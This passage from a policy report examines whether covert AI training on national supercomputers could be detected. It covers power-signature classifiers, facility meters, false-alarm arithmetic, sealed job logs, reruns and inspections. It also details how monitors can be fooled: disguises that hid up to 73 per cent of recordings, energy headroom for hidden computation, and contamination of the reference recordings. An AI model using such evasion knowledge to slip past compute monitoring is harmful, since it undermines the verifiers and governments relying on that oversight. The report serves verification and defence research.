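Training a model from scratch to a given level of ability also takes less computing over time. Vooturi and colleagues trained two models on Aurora, one dense and one a mixture of experts, that used the same computing per token. The mixture matched the dense model's final accuracy after about 500 billion tokens, an eighth of the training. The result comes from two tiny models on a handful of tests, and most developers have already switched to mixtures of experts, so they can't count on the same gain again. But if such improvements reduce the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a run that now needs 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would need 1.3 × 10^25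 in two years, and Frontier could do it in 33 days.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the rule. If the rule is meant to stop anyone from building a model more capable than today's best, the simulation machines are a minor threat compared with the commercial sites. If it is meant to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability, the machines become more dangerous as training methods improve, even if nobody adds a processor. They also matter more if inspectors watch the commercial sites closely, because a machine a hundredth the size of Colossus 2 could then be one of the largest that nobody is checking.

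### What would fit into a year's schedule

One node-hour on Frontier provides about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP at 32 per cent of peak. A project with 2 million node-hours, at the top of the usual range for an award, could therefore do 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. In practice it would probably do less, because mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently. Vooturi and colleagues had to write their own software for Aurora's GPUs to speed up their models by as much as 1.7 times. Still, one large award would give a dishonest user roughly the compute used to train one of the strongest open models of 2024.

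The table extends this to the other machines. Two per cent of the year is close to one large award on Frontier, and 10 per cent is about five weeks of the whole machine. The ranges run from 40 per cent of benchmark speed to full benchmark speed. Oak Ridge measured Frontier directly, so the table gives only the estimate at 32 per cent of peak for that machine.

| Machine | FLOP in 2% of a year | FLOP in 10% of a year | FLOP in a whole year |
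|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 4.3–11 × 10^24 | 2.1–5.3 × 10^25 | 2.1–5.3 × 10^26 |
| Aurora | 3.0–7.3 × 10^24 | 1.5–3.7 × 10^25 | 1.5–3.7 × 10^26 |
| Frontier | 2.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| LineShine | 2.0–5.0 × 10^24 | 1.0–2.5 × 10^25 | 1.0–2.5 × 10^26 |

On Frontier and Aurora, 10 per cent of computing time is a reasonable upper bound for a run that outsiders would not notice. The director can award at least that much even after the two public competitions have taken their largest shares, so the facility could use it without cancelling an announced project. The groups that normally receive this time would notice losing it, which suggests the true figure is lower. Spreading the work over the year would improve the operator's efficiency. A tenth of Frontier is about 7,500 half-modules, and AxoNN still reached 36 per cent of peak at around that size.

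The bound is harder to set for LineShine, because the Shenzhen centre doesn't publish a comparable account of who gets its time. If 10 per cent of that time could also be diverted unnoticed, each of the three open machines could carry a training run of about 10^25 FLOP in a year, the size of the largest runs of 2024. None could carry a run of 10^26 FLOP without displacing a large part of its scientific programme.

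El Capitan's schedule is secret, and the time available for a training run depends on how much warhead work the laboratory is willing to postpone. Three to four months on the whole machine would be enough for the trillion-parameter run.

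## Whether power measurements can tell training from simulation

El Capitan's secret schedule could hide a run of that size from outsiders, but the machine would still draw electricity. The total for a month is a poor guide to what a machine computed. A second-by-second record of its power draw is more promising, because when a program makes thousands of processors work and wait together, the power draw rises and falls in a pattern.

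### The rhythm of a training run

During the forward and backward passes, the processors do arithmetic almost constantly and draw a lot of power. While they exchange and average gradients, much of their arithmetic circuitry is idle and the power drops. It climbs again when the next batch starts.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model of this cycle that Ko and Zhu developed to study power-grid stability. In the model, each cycle lasts between two-thirds of a second and two seconds, arithmetic takes up 55 to 80 per cent of that time, and power falls by about 30 per cent during communication. All the processors go through the cycle in step, so their dips add up in the building's total power. On a single NVIDIA A100, which has no other processors to exchange gradients with, Kimpson's team measured a ripple of only about 0.4 per cent.

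The rhythm of the power draw also varies, because every processor has to wait for the slowest one. An overheating chip or a congested link can slow the whole run by tens of per cent, for anything from seconds to hours.

One beat per second is typical, but it isn't a law. The time between updates depends on the model, the batch and the machine:

seconds per update ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens per batch ÷ FLOP per second achieved

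At 4.6 exaflop/s, all of Frontier would take 21 seconds per update to train the dense trillion-parameter model with a batch of 16 million tokens, and about ten minutes with a batch of 480 million. A mixture-of-experts model that used 37 billion parameters per token would need only 0.8 seconds per update with the smaller batch. A verifier would therefore have to look for power swings that repeat at any interval from under a second to about ten minutes.

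### Why simulations have a rhythm too

Each time step of a simulation consists of arithmetic inside the blocks, then an exchange along their edges. Processors that finish early have to wait. *PKDGRAV3* (2016), a paper on a program that simulates the growth of structure in the universe, describes a run that took twice as long because the other nodes had to wait for one substandard node at each step. A slow chip delays a training run in the same way.

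The best public record of such behaviour comes from Summit, Frontier's predecessor. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) analyses a year of readings from all 4,626 Summit nodes, covering more than 840,000 jobs. It attributes the machine's large power swings to big programs whose nodes work in step. A few swings reached 7 megawatts, on a machine whose power use peaked at 13 megawatts. But 96.9 per cent of jobs had no swing above the paper's threshold of 868 watts per node.

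Shin and colleagues looked for regular patterns in the power swings and found that a period of about 200 seconds was especially common, in jobs of several sizes. That is well within the range of 21 seconds to ten minutes expected for training the dense model on Frontier. Their analysis cannot show whether power also swings about once a second during simulations, because they averaged the readings over ten seconds, which removes swings that fast.

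On Summit, the total from the node sensors differed from the readings of the main switchboard meters by 11 per cent on average, but the swings in power matched in timing and size. A verifier can therefore use a meter outside the computer to record much the same pattern as the sensors inside it.

Training and simulation may still differ in how the work per step changes over a run. A training run repeats nearly the same work for every update, whereas the steps of the *PKDGRAV3* simulation became much faster as matter clumped together and the program could relax its accuracy. Many other simulations do equal work at every step, so this difference would not distinguish them from training.

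Average power is less useful than the pattern of power use. *Understanding Power and Energy Utilization in Large Scale Production Physics Simulation Codes* (Ryujin, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements of programs at the Livermore and Sandia weapons laboratories. It found that a processor's rated power does not indicate what a simulation typically draws, and that the large Livermore codes were significantly more efficient than the rating would suggest. Zhao, Rrapaj and colleagues found a large gap between average and peak power at NERSC, a Department of Energy computing centre in Berkeley. A reading well below the maximum is therefore normal for a simulation, and a training run that spent much of its time waiting for data could produce the same reading.

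### Early attempts to recognise programs

The idea of identifying a scientific program by its electricity use is about ten years old. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) describes work from 2015 to 2017 meant to help computing centres catch users who abused their accounts. The researchers put one meter on the electricity supply of a 36-node rack of Intel Xeon processors at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and recorded 120 values a second. They ran each of 12 benchmark programs that imitate scientific codes 50 times, and trained a random forest (a classifier in which many decision trees vote) to recognise the programs.

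Two of the programs finished too quickly to analyse. For the others, the method achieved up to 97 per cent precision and 95 per cent recall, even with other jobs on the rack. Precision is the share of identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of a program's runs that the method finds.

Accuracy varied widely between programs. With nothing else running, the method identified three programs perfectly, including a fusion code, but it identified a solver for linear equations only 3 per cent of the time. It found every run of a sorting program, but 83 per cent of the runs it labelled as sorting were something else. Programs with flat power curves were the hardest to identify. Copos and Peisert did not test the method on a user trying to hide, and it can identify only programs it has already been trained on.

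A later project at Oak Ridge covered a whole leadership-class machine, Summit. In *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024) took more than 60,000 jobs from 2021 and averaged each one's power over ten-second intervals. They described each job's power curve by 186 numbers, such as the size of its swings, and grouped similar curves. A classifier then assigns each newly finished job to a known group or marks it as unknown. *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads* develops this into continuous monitoring.

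The Oak Ridge team had no list of true job types to check the groups against. The groups describe patterns of power use, such as those of heavy or light computing, and a person has to inspect each new group before adding it. Such a system could alert a facility that the power use of a climate project's jobs had changed, but it wouldn't identify what kind of jobs they now were.

### Two tests close to the chip

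In 2026, researchers began to test directly whether hidden training can be detected. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, with at most eight GPUs at a time. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, including 65 scientific runs such as Fourier transforms and simulations of many bodies attracting each other.

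Their classifier, also a random forest, classified 30 seconds of readings at a time with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It detected 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of everything else. It also worked on GPU models absent from its training data, with at least 99.4 per cent accuracy on undisguised work.

The 3 per cent false-alarm rate covers all runs that were not training, including inference, scientific work, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs. Only 65 of these 537 runs, or 12 per cent, were scientific. If all runs had been equally long and every false alarm had come from the scientific ones, about a quarter of the scientific readings would have triggered an alarm. The true figure for simulations could be far lower, but it can't be calculated from the overall rate.

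Rahman and Tajdari also tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each. The classifier was right 95.2 per cent of the time on average against disguises from outside its training data, and between 43 and 87 per cent of the time against the hardest group. It detected disguises that used several GPUs at least 99.6 per cent of the time. All these results depend on accurate power readings, which an operator who controls the software could falsify unless the hardware prevents it.

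They explain the classifier's success partly by physics. Training does about three times as much computing per token as inference, so it needs more energy for the same text. This helps detect training that is falsely declared as inference. It helps much less when training is falsely declared as simulation, because there is no standard amount of energy for a step of a climate model.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 instead of using the GPU's own readings. They sampled the current ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings cover 17 language models, each in training and inference, and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on language models absent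 from its training data. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent at a sampling rate 256 times lower.

The clearest sign of training was the drop in power during each update, when the GPU is mostly moving numbers to and from memory and draws less power than during the passes before it. Every training recording in the collection contains at least one complete update. On Frontier, with 21 seconds between updates, most five-second recordings would contain none, so a verifier would need longer recordings.

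The 25 non-AI workloads consist of an idle GPU and short, repeated operations such as multiplying matrices, sorting numbers and copying data. Some of these operations are building blocks of simulations. But a full physics code combines many of them, exchanges data among thousands of processors and saves its results, while a single GPU running one operation in a loop does none of these things.

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time and the hardest one 48 to 88 per cent of the time. An extra rule designed for the hardest one raised its detection rate to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

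### One meter for the whole facility

Frontier has 37,632 GPU modules, so putting a probe on every one would be a huge undertaking. A single meter on the building's electricity supply would be much simpler, and Kimpson and colleagues studied this approach in their work on datacentre power. They had no recordings from a real site with many GPUs, so they generated artificial ones. In half of them, a large training run used 90 per cent of the AI computing power while several small training jobs ran in the background. In the other half, inference replaced the large run.

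Their detector cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces. For each piece it calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 beats per second. It then finds the path through the pieces that stays on a strong beat while changing frequency as little as possible:

score = (total strength of the beat along the path − total penalty for changes of frequency) ÷ number of pieces

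The score triggers an alarm if it is above a threshold that only 1 per cent of the inference recordings exceed. The method comes from sonar and gravitational-wave searches, which also look for faint, drifting signals.

With 200 recordings of each kind, the detector caught every training run when the beat drifted moderately and 96 per cent when it drifted most. A standard test for a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent with no drift but 23 per cent with moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. The 15-second averages that researchers matched to Frontier's job log would be far too slow for this method.

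The team also tested eight ways for an operator to hide the beat, each at several strengths. The detector still caught at least 95 per cent of the recordings in 43 of 46 settings. The most effective disguise hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but when the researchers combined the evidence from a whole day, they caught 87 per cent of the runs that used it, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent per run. In a trial with a very small model, this disguise required 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result. With that much extra computing, a 300-day run on Frontier would take about 19 months. Nobody has measured how much extra computing a large model would need.

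None of the recordings contains a physics simulation, so the 96 per cent and the 1 per cent apply only to an operator who declares its workload as inference. The corresponding figures for an operator who declares climate research are unknown.

Kimpson and colleagues say their method detects a regular schedule, not training itself. In a separate test, they generated five loads that had a regular beat but involved no training. Three classifiers labelled all five as training in at least 97 per cent of recordings. One of the loads, which represented a loop of ordinary non-AI calculations, is the closest thing in the study to a simulation advancing in time steps, but the researchers made it by smoothing the edges of their artificial training signal. The test therefore shows how the classifiers would label a simulation with such a beat, but not how many real simulations have one.

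A large dense model's beat, at 21 seconds per update, is also too slow for the detector. It lies far outside the range searched, and a 16-second piece would not contain one full beat. The researchers note that a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer pieces, but on a scientific machine that would move the search towards the 200-second swings that were common on Summit.

If a laboratory trained a language model but declared it as an AI weather model, even a perfect detector of training would not expose the false declaration, because it would show only that training was under way, which the laboratory had already declared.

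### What a power total cannot rule out

A rule with a FLOP limit also raises the question of how much computing took place, whatever its purpose. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how many hidden operations could fit into an honest-looking energy total. The total has three parts:

energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

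The verifier knows the total and the declaration, but the energy per operation is uncertain. On an A100 it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of 25. Most of the difference came from the precision, and most of the rest from the particular numbers in the calculation. Even with the precision fixed at 16 bits, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The verifier has to accept any total that an expensive honest job could explain, so a cheap job leaves energy to spare:

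hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The verifier can rely on whichever limit is lower.

Kimpson and colleagues express the amount of work that could be hidden as a fraction of declared capacity, the most operations the processor could do in that time at the declared precision. The worst case arises when the declared work uses 42 per cent of that capacity. The range of 1.09 picojoules, divided by 0.51 for the lowest-energy hidden operation they measured and multiplied by 0.42, leaves room for hidden work equal to 0.90 of capacity. The overhead adds 0.26, which brings the total to 1.16. The processor has just enough time for that much work, because 8-bit arithmetic runs at double speed in the remaining 58 per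 cent of the time. In the worst case, then, the power total cannot rule out more hidden operations than the processor could have done openly at the declared precision.

That figure is an upper limit, and nobody has shown that an operator could reach it. In a test with matched energy totals, the researchers hid 41% of the capacity.

The ceiling falls to 0.059 if the verifier repeats the declared work on its own equipment and knows the clock speed of the operator's processors, which no deployed method can yet establish. This figure holds only if the hidden work resembles the two pieces of a language model that the researchers measured and the processor stays loaded throughout.

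If the same six per cent applied to Frontier, it would come to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, more than twice a limit of 10^25. It might not apply, because the researchers measured individual A100s and give no equivalent for a whole facility.

The ceiling could also be higher if the declared work were a simulation instead of the 16-bit matrix multiplication used in these tests. A 64-bit simulation leaves the machine's low-precision circuits unused, and El Capitan ran 9.2 times as fast at low precision in its benchmarks. If a simulation left half of the machine's time free, low-precision work in that time could use more than four times the declared capacity. The energy limit might still be lower, but finding out would require measuring real physics codes on that processor.

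### Which processors the tests covered

None of the 2026 studies took measurements on AMD, Intel or Chinese processors.

| Study | Measurement | Hardware | Scientific work included | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copos and Peisert | One meter per rack | 36 nodes with Intel Xeon CPUs | 12 benchmark programs | Up to 97% precision; no AI training tested |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from the chip | Nine NVIDIA models, up to 8 GPUs | 65 short runs | 98.2% accuracy |
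| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on the power cables | One NVIDIA H200 | Basic operations, no full codes | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson and colleagues, datacentre power | One meter per facility | Simulated | None | At least 96% detection at 1% false alarms |
| Kimpson and colleagues, covert compute | Energy total | NVIDIA A100s | None | Ceiling of 1.16, or 0.059 with every restriction |

Of the top five supercomputers, only JUPITER uses NVIDIA processors. Rahman and Tajdari list AMD and Huawei chips among the hardware that still needs testing. The mechanism behind the signal should carry over, since synchronised training makes any processor alternate between working and waiting. But the size of the dip depends on how much power a chip draws while it waits, which could be very different for LineShine's CPUs than for a GPU.

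### False alarms in a year of honest jobs

A small error rate produces many errors at a busy centre. Oak Ridge's records for 2024 list 331,640 Frontier jobs. The table applies the published error rates to a year of legitimate work, although none of those rates comes from tests on full simulations.

| What the verifier checks | Honest cases per year | False-alarm rate | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|
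| Every job, one verdict each | 331,640 | 3.06% | About 10,100 |
| Only the largest 3% of jobs | About 9,950 | 3.06% | About 300 |
| A facility meter, every five minutes | 105,120 | 1% | About 1,050 |
| A facility meter, one verdict per day | 365 | 0.1% | About 0.4 |

Suppose one project trained a model on a tenth of the machine all year, in 365 day-long jobs. At 98.9 per cent detection, 361 of them would trigger an alarm. The chance that any given alarm was real would be:

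real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms) = 361 ÷ (361 + 10,100) ≈ 3.5%

An investigator would have to check about 29 alarms to find one real one. Checking only the largest jobs would improve the odds to better than even, because false alarms would fall to about 300 and the hidden run would still be among those jobs. The 3 per cent share comes from the Blue Waters records.

The first two rows use the favourable assumption that each job gets one verdict. The chip-level classifier gives a verdict for every 30 seconds of a job, so a one-hour job gets 120. If each verdict had an independent 3.06 per cent chance of being wrong, 98 per cent of honest one-hour jobs would trigger at least one alarm. A verifier would need a rule for combining the verdicts, such as acting only when most of them agree.

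Combining verdicts cuts the facility meter's false alarms from about a thousand a year to fewer than one, but only if the errors are unrelated. A real simulation whose power draw rises and falls at regular intervals would set off the alarm every five minutes for the same reason, so watching it for longer would make the verifier more confident in the wrong verdict.

Copos and Peisert warn of this base-rate problem in systems that search for anything unusual, but they argue that scientific centres are easier to monitor than ordinary computer networks because a few well-known programs account for most of the computing. This is reasonable for an open centre, where staff can learn what each program normally looks like. It is less useful to an outsider at a weapons laboratory, where every alarm would lead to a request for secret records, and a laboratory that received three such requests a day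 would soon stop answering them.

### An experiment on a real machine

A team with time on Frontier could measure the missing error rate. It would need a meter on the main supply that took about 20 readings a second, and meters on a few racks and nodes to show how much of the signal is lost between them and the main supply. The job log would show which jobs were training and which were simulation.

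The honest jobs should be complete climate, turbulence, fusion, materials and cosmology programs, run on real inputs at several sizes and time steps. Some should have steps that take about a second, because these are the most likely to resemble training. The training jobs should include language models and AI weather models, with batch sizes chosen so that updates take from half a second to several minutes. One group would run the jobs in a secret order, and a second group would receive only the meter recordings and decide which jobs were training.

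The second group should develop its detector on some programs and be tested on different ones. Otherwise the detector might only learn to recognise a particular climate code, as detectors in the early studies only learned to recognise their benchmarks.

The number of honest runs determines how low a false-alarm rate the experiment can establish. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent honest runs, the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below 1 per cent would take 300 runs, and showing one below 0.1 per cent would take 3,000. A half-hour run on 384 nodes, the number Oak Ridge used for its trillion-parameter test, takes 192 node-hours. The 300 runs would therefore need about 58,000 node-hours, and the 3,000 runs would need 576,000, close to the low end of a normal INCITE award. Repeated runs of one program would not count as independent,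 so the team would need dozens of different programs.

A few runs would have to fill the whole machine, since the power use of other jobs might hide the signal from 384 nodes. Ten half-hour runs on all 9,408 nodes would add 47,000 node-hours. Runs with the slowest updates would need to be longer, because only three ten-minute updates fit in half an hour. The team should then repeat the test on Aurora's Intel GPUs and, if the Shenzhen centre agreed, on LineShine.

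If simulations rarely triggered the detector, a third group should next try to disguise the training, because a low error rate on honest jobs is little evidence that the detector would catch an operator determined to hide it. If many simulations did trigger the detector, readings from a facility meter alone could not support an accusation. The verifier would have to compare each reading with a recording of the declared program's power use, which requires access to the site.

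## Whether outside inspectors could trust the records and enter the sites

A government that secretly trains a model at its own laboratory also controls the job log, telemetry and allocation records, and its staff can rewrite them before a verifier asks to see them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the verifier's work into checking that the operator did the computing it declared and checking that its machines ran no other large computations. Their proposals cover sites with thousands of AI chips, so they would apply to Frontier, which is equivalent to about 14,600 NVIDIA H100s. They add that it may be more practical to monitor only sites with hundreds of thousands of chips, but that would exclude all of the top five supercomputers.

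### Sealing the job log

A laboratory can prove later that it hasn't changed its records, without showing them to anyone at the time. Each evening it runs the day's job log through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and gives the string to the verifier. Changing even one entry in the log would change the string completely. If the verifier asks for the log a year later, it can run the same function, compare the two strings and confirm that nobody has edited the file since.

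In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest this kind of "cryptographic escrow" for governments that fear revealing too much at once. The parties could begin with a long delay between sealing a record and opening it, then shorten the delay as they gained confidence.

The seal proves an entry's age but not its accuracy, and Harack and colleagues warn that a lie could go undetected for the whole delay. Sealing still makes lying harder, because the staff would have to invent entries before knowing which ones the verifier would open, and those entries would have to agree with scientific papers that nobody had yet written.

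### Re-running a sample of the declared jobs

The verifier can test whether a sealed entry is true by repeating part of the job. Baker and colleagues describe this method mainly for AI, but say that it could also work for physics simulations. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, loads the earlier one, runs the declared program and compares the result with the later one. It does this on a trusted cluster, a small computer that the verifier supplies and operates. The laboratory controls what information leaves the room and can limit it to little more than a pass or a fail.

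The sample can be quite small:

chance of finding a false segment = 1 − (1 − share of segments that are false)^(number re-run)

Suppose a laboratory gave a tenth of its computing to a hidden run and filled the gap in its log with invented climate simulations. The verifier would need to test 29 segments of the log, chosen at random in proportion to their node-hours, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one invented segment. If only 1 per cent of the computing was invented, it would need to test about 300. These figures assume that a false segment always fails the test. Baker and colleagues list many extra checks that would make forgery harder, but they are unsure which would be enough.

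Large simulations would be harder to re-run than most AI models. A job that filled Frontier could save 1.9 petabytes at each checkpoint, far more than a small trusted cluster could hold in memory. The verifier might instead re-run one block of the simulated space, but would need a record of the values that neighbouring blocks sent to that block.

Rounding can also keep a rerun from matching the original exactly, because processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which can change the last digit of the result. For AI inference, Baker and colleagues suggest using whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same answer in any order. A turbulence code that needs 64-bit precision cannot easily do that, and turbulence magnifies small differences. A discrepancy of one part in 10^16 would exceed one part in 10,000 after doubling 40 times. The verifier would have to keep the rerun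 segments short or compare averages instead of exact values.

A correct result also doesn't prove that the job needed all the time the laboratory declared for it. Baker and colleagues propose an accounting rule:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × share of peak achieved)

The weak point is the assumed share of peak performance. Many scientific codes achieve only a few per cent, so a small error in that figure has a large effect. If the verifier assumed 1 per cent for a code that achieved 2, half the declared time would be free for something else, and the opposite error would make half of an honest laboratory's time look unexplained. Timing the program on the trusted cluster would help, but it would show only how fast the submitted version runs.

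An open laboratory could avoid many of these difficulties. Baker and colleagues would allow inspection methods that don't protect secrets when the work isn't sensitive. An inspector could read a climate group's source code, watch the staff compile it and follow the job to its output.

Another suggested check is whether a declaration makes sense for the organisation that made it. An AI company that claimed to have used $1 billion of computing for weather simulations would look suspicious. This check is much less useful at a national laboratory, where weather simulation is normal work.

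### Meters and network taps that the verifier controls

Inspectors can check the jobs in the log by re-running them, but this cannot reveal a job that the staff left out. To find omitted jobs, inspectors need their own measurements of everything the machine did. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, which copy a random sample of the data passing between processors, and sensors such as power meters.

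The laboratory would worry that the verifier could use these devices to spy, and the verifier would worry that the laboratory could tamper with them. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design. The laboratory could then take apart a random sample of the devices, while the verifier sealed the rest in cases that would show any tampering. Inspectors could read the data on site under supervision, so the devices would not need to transmit anything.

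One sensor per chip would give the smallest errors, while one per rack would be cheaper and less precise.

At a scientific centre, taps might reveal more than meters would, because training and many simulations send data between processors in different patterns. Taps could also record the edge values needed to re-run a single block. However, Baker and colleagues say tapping all the traffic would require changes to proprietary networking hardware. The verifier could not use encrypted traffic unless the laboratory shared the key. Taps also might not distinguish a language model from an AI weather model of similar design.

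Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often replace advanced technology. Inspectors could count the chips at a site and install cameras to check that none were removed. At a well-documented supercomputer, this would confirm the machine's size but not what it was computing. Scher and Thiergart would also exclude computers without "AI chips" from monitoring. If that term covered only GPUs and similar accelerators, monitoring would miss LineShine, which trains models on CPUs. Baker and colleagues list CPUs with powerful AI circuits among the edge cases a rule would have to address.

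### Comparing power with recordings of declared work

Most tests of power readings have checked whether a recording looks like training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, checked whether it looks like the work the operator declared. This matters for a scientific centre because a simulation with a regular power pattern need not trigger an alarm if the verifier already has a recording of it.

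Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and made 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work consisted of leaving the GPU idle and running a small language model, which included reading prompts and generating text. Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and used those of declared work to fit an isolation forest, a program that repeatedly splits data at random and scores a window as more unusual the fewer splits it takes to separate it from the rest. Kimpson then used separate recordings of declared work to set the threshold at the score that 5 per cent of their windows exceeded. An alarm began when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

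The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, although it had been given no examples of training. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared work, with a median delay of three seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. If every GPU module on Frontier had such a monitor, and each raised one false alarm per 8.8 hours, the verifier would receive more than 4,000 false alarms an hour.

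The method depends entirely on the recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the GPU's idle time. A verifier would notice this fault quickly, but other faults had no obvious signs. In one test, idle time was missing from the recordings that defined normal work but present in those that set the threshold. This raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, and it gave no alarms on declared work either. Training mixed into the recordings could also stop the monitor from detecting training, and in some tests a few per cent was enough.

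Kimpson concludes that the verifier must witness the recordings and then regularly run known training to check that the monitor reacts. A monitor that passes this check may still miss training that looks more like the declared work.

An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. The monitor raised alarms almost continuously during undeclared non-AI calculations, so an inspector would still have to find out what had run.

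### A centre whose programs change every week

Kimpson tested a short list of declared work on one GPU and did not measure how the effort grows as the list gets longer. The implications for a scientific centre are therefore inferences.

Suppose a centre has 75 projects, each using four programs at three job sizes, and the scientists update every program once a month. The verifier would need 10,800 recordings a year, or about 30 a day. If each took 14 minutes on 384 nodes, they would use about a million node-hours, a little over 1 per cent of Frontier's annual capacity. Kimpson found that checks based on a recording from a single session wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. Repeating every recording in three sessions would raise the share of capacity used to between 3 and 4 per cent, and if the programs were also updated weekly, it would rise to about 16 per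 cent.

The centre might manage with monthly updates, but witnessing the recordings would be harder than finding the computing time. At least 30 times a day, an inspector would have to confirm that a program contained only what its developers said. Scientists would also lose flexibility, since someone who fixed a bug might have to wait for a new recording before starting a large job. The centre could limit the burden by recording only the programs behind its biggest jobs and freezing them for a few months at a time.

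A long list of permitted programs could also weaken the check. Each new recording widens the range of power patterns that count as normal, so hidden training is more likely to resemble one of them. If the centre openly trains a model such as AuroraGPT, the recordings must include training. The monitor would then accept a similar training run, and the verifier would need another way to find out which model the centre was training.

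### Interviews and whistleblowers

Staff may know about a hidden run even if no instrument detects it. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit an office secured by the verifier. If every visit lasted the same length of time, managers could not tell who had reported something. An engineer could read the laboratory's declaration on a supervised computer and say whether it matched the work done. Staff might also reveal something unintentionally by contradicting one another in ordinary interviews.

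Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because a government could limit the secret to a small, loyal group. They count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 529 to Meta's Llama 3, but a laboratory that copied a published design might need far fewer people. AI agents could reduce the number further.

At an open centre, a whistleblower programme should also include the outside scientists who would lose computing time to a large hidden run.

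### What an inspector could not see at a weapons laboratory

At Livermore or Los Alamos, all these methods could expose information that the laboratory has to protect.

| Method | What it could expose |
|---|---|
| Opening a sealed job log | Which programs ran, when and on how many nodes |
| Re-running a segment | Source code and the state of a simulated warhead |
| Recording power | How long each stage of a calculation lasts |
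| Tapping the network | Simulated pressures and temperatures passing between nodes |
| Interviewing staff | Classified knowledge, if an answer goes too far |

A trusted cluster is supposed to solve this problem by releasing only a verdict. But the United States would have to load a warhead simulation onto a computer supplied by a rival and be certain that the data could not get out. It is hard to imagine either the American or the Chinese government agreeing to that.

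Baker and colleagues also consider using an AI agent as the inspector, which would require both governments to trust the same agent. It could read the code inside the sealed room and report a verdict, and the operators could then wipe its memory.

Harack and colleagues describe this conflict as a tradeoff between transparency and security. They judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort, and they intend their methods to work for military users too. One of their ideas, which they call highly speculative, is to put AI chips in a shipping container, let the verifier inspect it, and then seal it with sensors inside. The military could then move the container to a secret location while the sensors showed that nobody had tampered with the chips. Hiding the location would do little for El Capitan, because its address is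 public and its secrets are in its programs.

### What nuclear inspection offers

Much of the AI literature borrows from nuclear arms control. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work into two parts, an approach adapted from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether declarations are both correct and complete. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask questions but does not by itself establish a violation.

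Kimpson also compares power monitoring to proposals for identifying nuclear warheads, in which inspectors would measure a warhead known to be genuine and use the result as a template for checking others. It is hard to prove that the first warhead is genuine, and a power monitor similarly depends on a genuine first recording.

Harack and colleagues point to the 1991 START treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to broadcast technical data from missile flight tests and not deny each other access to it. A computing treaty could similarly forbid a laboratory from encrypting the traffic that the verifier had agreed to tap.

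The most useful precedent for new weapons computers may be the IAEA's practice of inspecting facilities during construction, partly to look for hidden rooms. Livermore unveiled El Capitan about four months before the machine was due to move to a classified network. Inspectors could use a similar interval on Mission, the machine planned for Los Alamos, to count its processors, install meters and record unclassified programs. They would still have no recordings of the classified programs that ran later.

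Arms-control inspections are a limited precedent for inspecting national laboratories. IAEA inspectors mainly check civilian nuclear material, and American and Soviet inspectors visited bases and factories under the missile treaties. These arrangements did not give either superpower access to the other's warhead design laboratories. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. At a weapons laboratory, that inference would be unfair unless the treaty specified in advance what the laboratory could withhold.

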